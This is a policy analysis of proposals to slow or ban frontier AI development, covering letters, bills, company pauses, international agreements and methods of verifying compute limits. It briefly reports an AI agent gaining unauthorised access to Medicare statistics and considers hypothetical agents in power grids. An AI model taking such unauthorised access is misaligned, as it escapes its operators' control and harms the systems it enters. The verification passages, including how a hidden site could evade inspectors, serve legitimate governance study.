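The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200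 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, so CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) makes the letter sound more drastic than it was. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and expected the need to arise "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

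A trigger is only useful if everyone knows what it is. In his November essay, Amodei suggests that a qualified agency set capability thresholds and block the training or release of any model that crosses them without a matching improvement in safety, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be. They will be hard to agree on, and companies will have an interest in setting them just above whatever they plan to build next. The same essay calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is compatible with this proposal because the agency would block one company's model without stopping the others.

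### A fixed moratorium

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed, including Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped, and critics said that a pause would hold back innovation and give an advantage to anyone who carried on.

Such a moratorium has the advantage that nobody has to agree on a danger sign. But its end date is unrelated to safety. When it arrives, the models may be no easier to control, and companies that have spent six months collecting chips and ideas can catch up quickly. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the time. That year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers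 of later ones.

The word "moratorium" also causes confusion. Hunt, a member of the British House of Lords, uses it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to mean a conditional ban, which has no end date and lasts until scientists agree that development can proceed safely.

### A ban on superintelligence

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

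Over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) adds Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Such a broad group could probably agree only because the statement leaves so much open, including who would establish the consensus and how much public support would be enough. In a poll that a reader quoted in a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Polls like this suggest that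 the ban would be popular, but they do not settle when to lift it.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and a new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the destruction of any forbidden system. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. The ban would be permanent, but the bill also contains a separate pause on all advanced AI development, which would end once the agency was running and had clear rules and procedures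 for reviewing models.

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is far too wide for its purpose. Amodei writes that AI is already "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", so a prosecutor could argue that models on sale today qualify. The second is closer to what supporters of a ban fear, but a regulator could test for it only in simulations.

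In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September with support from several parties. It would ban superintelligence domestically and require the government to lead efforts towards a worldwide ban, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws. The government does not support the bill.

### What governments have endorsed

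By early December 2026, no national parliament was known to have adopted a pause or a ban. Governments have come closest to endorsing one in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). When it appeared on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU had signed it, including the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. The leaders wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

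The call does not ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. It is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Even so, its signatories want states to meet when a model crosses a threshold, so they accept that some level of capability should change what governments do. Jetten signed three months after his state secretary declined to name such a level.

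Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, dismissed the initiative as too slow, arguing that a global agreement would take years while the EU and the United States could already hold developers to existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the timing, but enforcing those laws would punish companies for break-ins without limiting what they may build.

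President Trump refused to slow AI development. He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). At the United Nations later that month, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but no policy followed.

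The Chinese reaction was also hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The complaint has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants China to join eventually, but he also wants tighter controls on its chips and chipmaking equipment. Those controls are designed to keep China behind, which makes it hard to persuade China to slow down.

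### What the developers have paused themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in 2026, which is some evidence of what is feasible. Altman said the Hugging Face intrusion had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It still released GPT-6 Astra in September and had reached GPT-6.2 by December.

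Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although there was no emergency. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public and delayed the full internal use of one. None of this work had resumed by early December. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

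Investors did not seem alarmed when Amodei announced the delay. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public earlier in November, were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the decision.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop part of its work for some weeks and remain a leading developer. They are weaker evidence that it could do so through a long pause, or one it did not want. Each company chose what to stop and could decide when to restart, and its competitors did not have to follow. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Amodei's plan.

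Several critics object to letting a company set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it called for everyone to slow down. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* adds that competitors who agree to restrict output may break antitrust law. Both problems are reasons for a government to set the pace instead. But the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, fears that nobody will control the officials who can switch AI off. A parliament could reduce that risk by writing the thresholds into law and letting companies appeal to a court.

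### Would development move abroad?

The usual objection to a pause by one company or country is that others will overtake it. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined.

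A company that delays by six weeks therefore loses part of its lead over American rivals, but this makes almost no difference to China's position. A pause of one or two years by all American companies would last longer than their whole lead over China. Amodei counts on chip controls to slow China down in the meantime. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat without new ones. But nobody knows by how much, and a government that fears losing the race is unlikely to rely on such a slowdown.

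thezvi also asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The question is a good one, because Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. A worldwide pause would remove only the first.

### What the extra time would buy

Amodei argues that extra time is more useful now than in 2023, because current models are good enough for researchers to see what goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic's delay has so far produced clearer results for security than for alignment. Fixing 18,000 weaknesses in a company's systems makes those systems harder for thieves or a misbehaving model to get through, but it does not show that the next model will do what its operators intend.

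Slowing development by a year would be very valuable if someone discovered a method of control in that time. Miotti therefore goes too far in saying that slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction, since companies would still reach superintelligence. But his objection does apply to plans that only add time, because a company that has learned nothing by the end of a waiting period may proceed anyway. A threshold or a conditional ban would require it to keep waiting. Amodei's proposed law would combine a waiting period with thresholds, and the thresholds are probably the more important part.

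### Defining and checking a limit

Supporters of a ban disagree about what to ban. Sanders and Casar's bill refers to human-level performance, but Casar speaks of AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Miotti's definition also includes the condition that no human can control the system. A regulator could be certain that a system met this condition only after someone had built it and lost control of it.

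Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asks countries to halt recursive self-improvement specifically. A ban on an activity is easier to apply than a ban on a level of intelligence, because inspectors can look at how a company works. But this line is also hard to draw, because Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and companies will hand the remaining steps to AI one at a time. A law would have to specify which decisions must stay with people, such as the choice of training methods and the approval of each large run.

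The four proposals also require different kinds of checks. Anthropic warned in June that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Large data centres are hard to hide, but a government can know where one is without knowing what its computers are doing. A halt to all large training runs is therefore the easiest limit to verify from outside. A waiting period is much harder to verify, because a model uses the same electricity for forbidden research as for permitted safety work.

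Verifying that a company is observing a waiting period requires people inside the company. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models with privileges similar to those of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. According to thezvi, developers are not giving evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If full access is difficult to get at companies that volunteered, it will be harder for American inspectors to get at Chinese companies, or for Chinese inspectors at American ones.

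### A ban in a country without developers

A ban in the Netherlands alone would change little at first, because the country has no frontier developer and EU law gives it little power to keep foreign models out. If the ban used the American bill's broad definition and survived in court, Dutch users might lose access to models they already depend on, though people in other countries would keep it.

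A Dutch ban could still have some effect later. If the United States restricted development, companies would look for another country with enough electricity, chips and engineers, and each ban already in place would leave them fewer countries to choose from. The value of a Dutch ban would therefore depend on other countries acting, and for now it would mostly be a precaution.

Sobel's bill would oblige the government to seek an international agreement. This part would suit the Netherlands better than the bill's domestic ban, and parliament could ask for it separately. Dassen's memorandum already goes in this direction. The cabinet rejected a ban in October, but a month earlier Jetten had asked for an institution that brings states together when AI reaches capability thresholds. The cabinet could propose the first thresholds itself, since this would require only a few experts and not a frontier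 developer.

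## Agreements between governments

A Dutch ban or licence would achieve much more if other countries adopted one too. States have good reason to want agreements on AI, because the risks cross borders. Australia could not have used its own laws to switch off the OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare statistics, because an American company was running it. But each state fears falling behind if it restrains its developers and other states do not restrain theirs.

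A simple model from game theory shows how this fear can defeat an agreement that everyone wants. Suppose countries A and B lead in AI, and each can either restrain its developers or let them race. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the outcome is for A and the second how good it is for B. The numbers are invented, and for now only their ranking matters.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
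| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If government B restrains its developers, government A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back does not change this result if nobody can check whether the promise is kept.

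Now suppose that each country can observe the other. The numbers are yearly, the agreement runs for ten years, and each country starts racing as soon as it catches the other doing so. A country that keeps its word gets 3 × 10 = 30. A country that cheats from the start and goes unnoticed for *T* years gets:

4T + 2 × (10 − T) = 20 + 2T

Cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than five years. A country that gets caught after one year ends up with 22.

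This is too optimistic if a short lead in AI turns out to be decisive, because inspectors would then have to find a violation within months. But the table may overstate how much governments would value racing alone. If leaders believed that even the winner of a race would probably lose control of its AI, racing alone might be worth 2 to them instead of 4. Each government would then hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Shared scientific assessments can therefore help even when they aren't binding, and most of what governments have agreed so far is of this kind.

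| Instrument | Who takes part | What it commits states to |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | From 28 countries and the EU in 2023 to almost 90 countries and organisations in 2026 | Statements of intent |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations | Nothing |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Voluntary cooperation on tests |
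| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, and the EU | Legal duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | All UN members | A yearly report and meetings |
| REAIM, on military AI | 35 states for the 2026 text | Principles without legal force |
| US–China incident channel | The United States and China | Warning each other of serious incidents, with the details still open |

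### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU met for a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The United States, China and the Netherlands signed the closing declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The countries also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, and the British government provided the secretariat. An interim version appeared before the next summit in 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report's mandate is to summarise evidence without recommending policies, which probably made it easier for governments that disagree about policy to nominate experts.

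Governments made their most ambitious promise in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries, including the Netherlands, agreed with the EU to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit. China did not sign. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 now contain similar requirements.

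The countries never agreed on the thresholds. The Paris summit of February 2025 was mainly about investment and the public benefits of AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even its mild closing statement. A year later in New Delhi, almost 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. The summits have gained signatories but now deal much less with their original subject. The Dutch cabinet could still act on the promise made in Seoul. In June 2026 Aerdts told young people that no threshold existed, but she did not mention that the Netherlands had agreed two years earlier to help draw some up.

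### The network of institutes

The safety institutes founded their network in San Francisco in November 2024. The first members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. In late 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Netherlands is represented only through the EU, so the cabinet wants its own link to the network.

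In their joint exercises, the network's members run the same tests on the same models and compare the results. A treaty with capability thresholds would need tests whose results every party accepts, and these governments are closer to having them than any other group. Members have no obligation to share a model or warn the others about one. China, whose agreement on the tests would matter most, is not a member.

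### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. It takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it applies only to those that have ratified it.

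Parties must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, parties may either apply the convention's rules or take other suitable measures. The convention does not cover defence, and parties need not apply it to national security. Research and development are also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that enters medical records during a test might therefore be covered, but this would need a legal argument, much as it would under the EU's AI Act.

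No court enforces the convention, but parties report to a conference where the others can question them. For frontier models, the convention's most useful clause is probably the one that requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, though it doesn't cover the development of a dangerous model. When the Netherlands chairs the Council of Europe in 2027, it could ask the parties to publish their assessments.

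### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which can impose anything on a government or a company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and write a yearly report. Its mandate excludes military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings for all member states, and the Assembly scheduled the first two for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

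The panel's reports will overlap with those of Bengio's group. Its advantage is that countries without an AI industry had a say in choosing its members, so they may trust it more. Its weakness is opposition from the United States, whose developers it most needs to understand. The United States cast one of the two votes against the members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026, with 117 votes in favour. To avoid duplication, the panel would do best to leave the technical review to Bengio's group and concentrate on what the findings mean for poorer countries.

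### REAIM and military AI

The Netherlands has more experience negotiating on military AI than on frontier models. In February 2023, it and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for the responsible use of military AI.

In Seoul in September 2024, about as many countries endorsed a more specific "blueprint", which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States supported it but China did not. At the third REAIM summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, including the Netherlands, Britain, France and Germany. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced military AI, did not. Support may have fallen partly because the texts had become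 more detailed, and probably also because the government in Washington had changed.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made some progress with one of them on 25 November 2026, when he and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, agreed on a joint text in Beijing. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026) covers trade, climate, science and many other subjects. In Xinhua's Chinese version, the two countries support stronger multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the UN, and agree to hold bilateral talks on arms control. They also recognise the need for international cooperation on the risks of AI in general. The text does not mention REAIM. China may prefer a forum in which every state has a vote and agreement is slow, but the arms control talks give Dutch diplomats a regular chance to ask what China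 would accept.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important talks for frontier models are between the United States and China, which have nearly all the leading developers. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng arranged the dialogue, and their teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the next summit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports.

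That summit took place in Washington in late September. Afterwards, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would start. According to InfoCom, a Greek trade news site, the White House also did not specify which incidents would justify an alert or what information the two sides would share.

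The American and Chinese accounts of the dialogue differ on its name and, more importantly, on its purpose. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke only of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo described the dialogue as one channel among several and said the UN should be the main one for governing AI. Trump rejects any international scheme of that kind. Beijing therefore sees the talks as an addition to global rules, but they may be the most cooperation Washington will accept.

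Describing the American aims on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would let each government judge what the other's test results mean.

The dialogue was supposed to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 17 November the talks were still due (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later in Shenzhen, but no separate session of the dialogue was publicly known by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. The silence is still a little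 discouraging, because the Chinese government did announce it when the Board of Trade that the two countries set up this year first met, by video on 13 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Bessent did report one result from Shenzhen, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and no autonomous AI for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These are different promises, since a drone that selects its own target makes a military decision, but hardly a major one. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement settles which promise the presidents made. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued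 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention weapons.

The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue achieves nothing else. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid may take it for an attack by the other state, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree on when to send an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests sending one whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's standard but not Chan's. Triolo's is better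 for preventing misunderstandings, since the victim does not know in the first hours how bad the damage will be.

Triolo also points out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law for frontier developers. Delays by companies would slow the channel between Washington and Beijing. OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare intrusion and longer to tell Australia, an American ally.

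### How inspectors could check a limit

A limit on training would require the two countries to reveal much more to each other. Suppose several states agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP without joint approval. Most proposals for checking compliance with such an agreement begin with the chips.

Each state would first declare its large data centres, with their location, power supply and number of AI chips. The others would compare the list with satellite images, electricity use and chipmakers' sales records. A giant site would be hard to leave out, but a medium-sized one would not. A hidden cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, delivers:

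10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

The site would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under ten months while drawing little more than 10 megawatts, about a tenth of what the largest sites of 2024 used. In the ten-year model above, a government does not gain overall by cheating for ten months, but finding the site afterwards would not undo the training.

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites. They would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the sales records, and check the cables, because a large training run needs fast connections between thousands of chips. Missing chips would be a sign of a hidden site. But inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, and an operator can stop a forbidden run before they arrive.

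Checks in the chips themselves could fill that gap. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match. They would need to examine only a few chips. If a secret run uses 5 per cent of the chips at a site and inspectors pick 60 at random, their chance of finding at least one of them is:

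1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

The method misses chips made without this function, chips whose owner has tampered with it, and every chip at a hidden site. Companies are also nervous about it, because inspectors who repeat part of a training run need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. A secure room that both sides control might solve this, but rival states have never tried such a system for AI.

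All three checks concern large training runs. They would miss gains from letting a model reason for longer and research that existing models do to develop their successors, so a treaty that limited only training compute would cover less of the risk each year. States would also need evaluators inside the companies and information from their own intelligence services.

### What the nuclear treaty teaches

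Dassen would like a treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament. Inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, and they might do the same with AI chips. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than sixty years later only nine have them, partly because of the treaty.

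Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the material it had declared. The agency then drew up an additional protocol, approved in 1997, that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places in countries that accept it. An AI treaty should include this kind of access from the start, because even a medium-sized hidden site can do a lot of AI work.

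Inspections can miss the theft of technology, as the Netherlands learned from the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the 1970s Khan, who worked for a Dutch supplier of the uranium company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Pakistan still needed years to build the factories, whereas someone who stole the weights of a frontier model would need only enough computers to run it. A treaty would therefore have to set security standards for developers as well as limits on training.

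The comparison with the nuclear treaty fails where it matters most for Dassen's plan. The United States and the Soviet Union supported that treaty because it mainly restricted other countries. A treaty on frontier AI would have to restrict the United States and China themselves, and the countries most eager to sign it would have very little to give up.

### What middle powers could do

Middle powers would therefore have to change what the two leading countries stand to gain. If they lowered each country's payoff from racing by more than one point in the table, racing alone would be worth less than the 3 a country gets when both hold back, and racing alongside the other country would be worth less than the 1 it gets by holding back alone. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

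The most obvious penalty is to close markets to developers that refuse the coalition's rules, as Dassen proposes. The EU has 450 million relatively wealthy consumers, and Rijksoverheid regards this market as one of Europe's main strengths. But the United States could respond with tariffs or by withholding its models, on which European companies and governments depend. The threat would be more credible if the members first built enough computing power and good enough models to manage for a year without American models. Closing European markets would hurt Chinese developers less, because they earn much of their revenue in China.

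A coalition could also use the supply chain to support verification. Besides ASML's machines, advanced AI chips depend on German optics, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory. Together, these countries could supply chipmakers only if they cooperate with verification. A chipmaker that bought new equipment would then have to record where its AI chips go and build a location check into them. This is more sensible than an embargo, because the customers could comply without closing a factory.

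ASML's monopoly gives the Netherlands less leverage than it might seem to. The leverage applies only to future chips, and developers already own millions. Taiwan would hesitate to join because it relies on the United States for its security, and ASML depends on American parts. The cabinet also does not want a confrontation. It plans to work with like-minded "middle powers" while staying close to the leading AI countries where it can.

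The Netherlands may have more to offer as an organiser. It started REAIM and, according to the cabinet, was the driving force behind the Semicon Coalition, in which European countries cooperate on chips. It has working relations with both the United States and China. Chinese experts quoted in *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (Zhang, 2026) think it could provide balance between the major powers. This is partly flattery, because China wants the Netherlands to cooperate less with American chip controls, but the American and Chinese governments would at least consider a technical proposal from the Netherlands.

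The best such proposal would be a trial in the Netherlands of ways to verify limits on AI. The government could declare a few large data centres, invite inspectors from South Korea, Japan or Britain, and let engineers try to deceive the inspectors. ASML and a chip designer could help test methods for checking where chips are located. The trial would cost far less than a frontier model and need no permission from the United States or China. It would not bind either country, but if a serious incident made both willing to accept limits, negotiators would not have to spend the first two years finding out which checks work.
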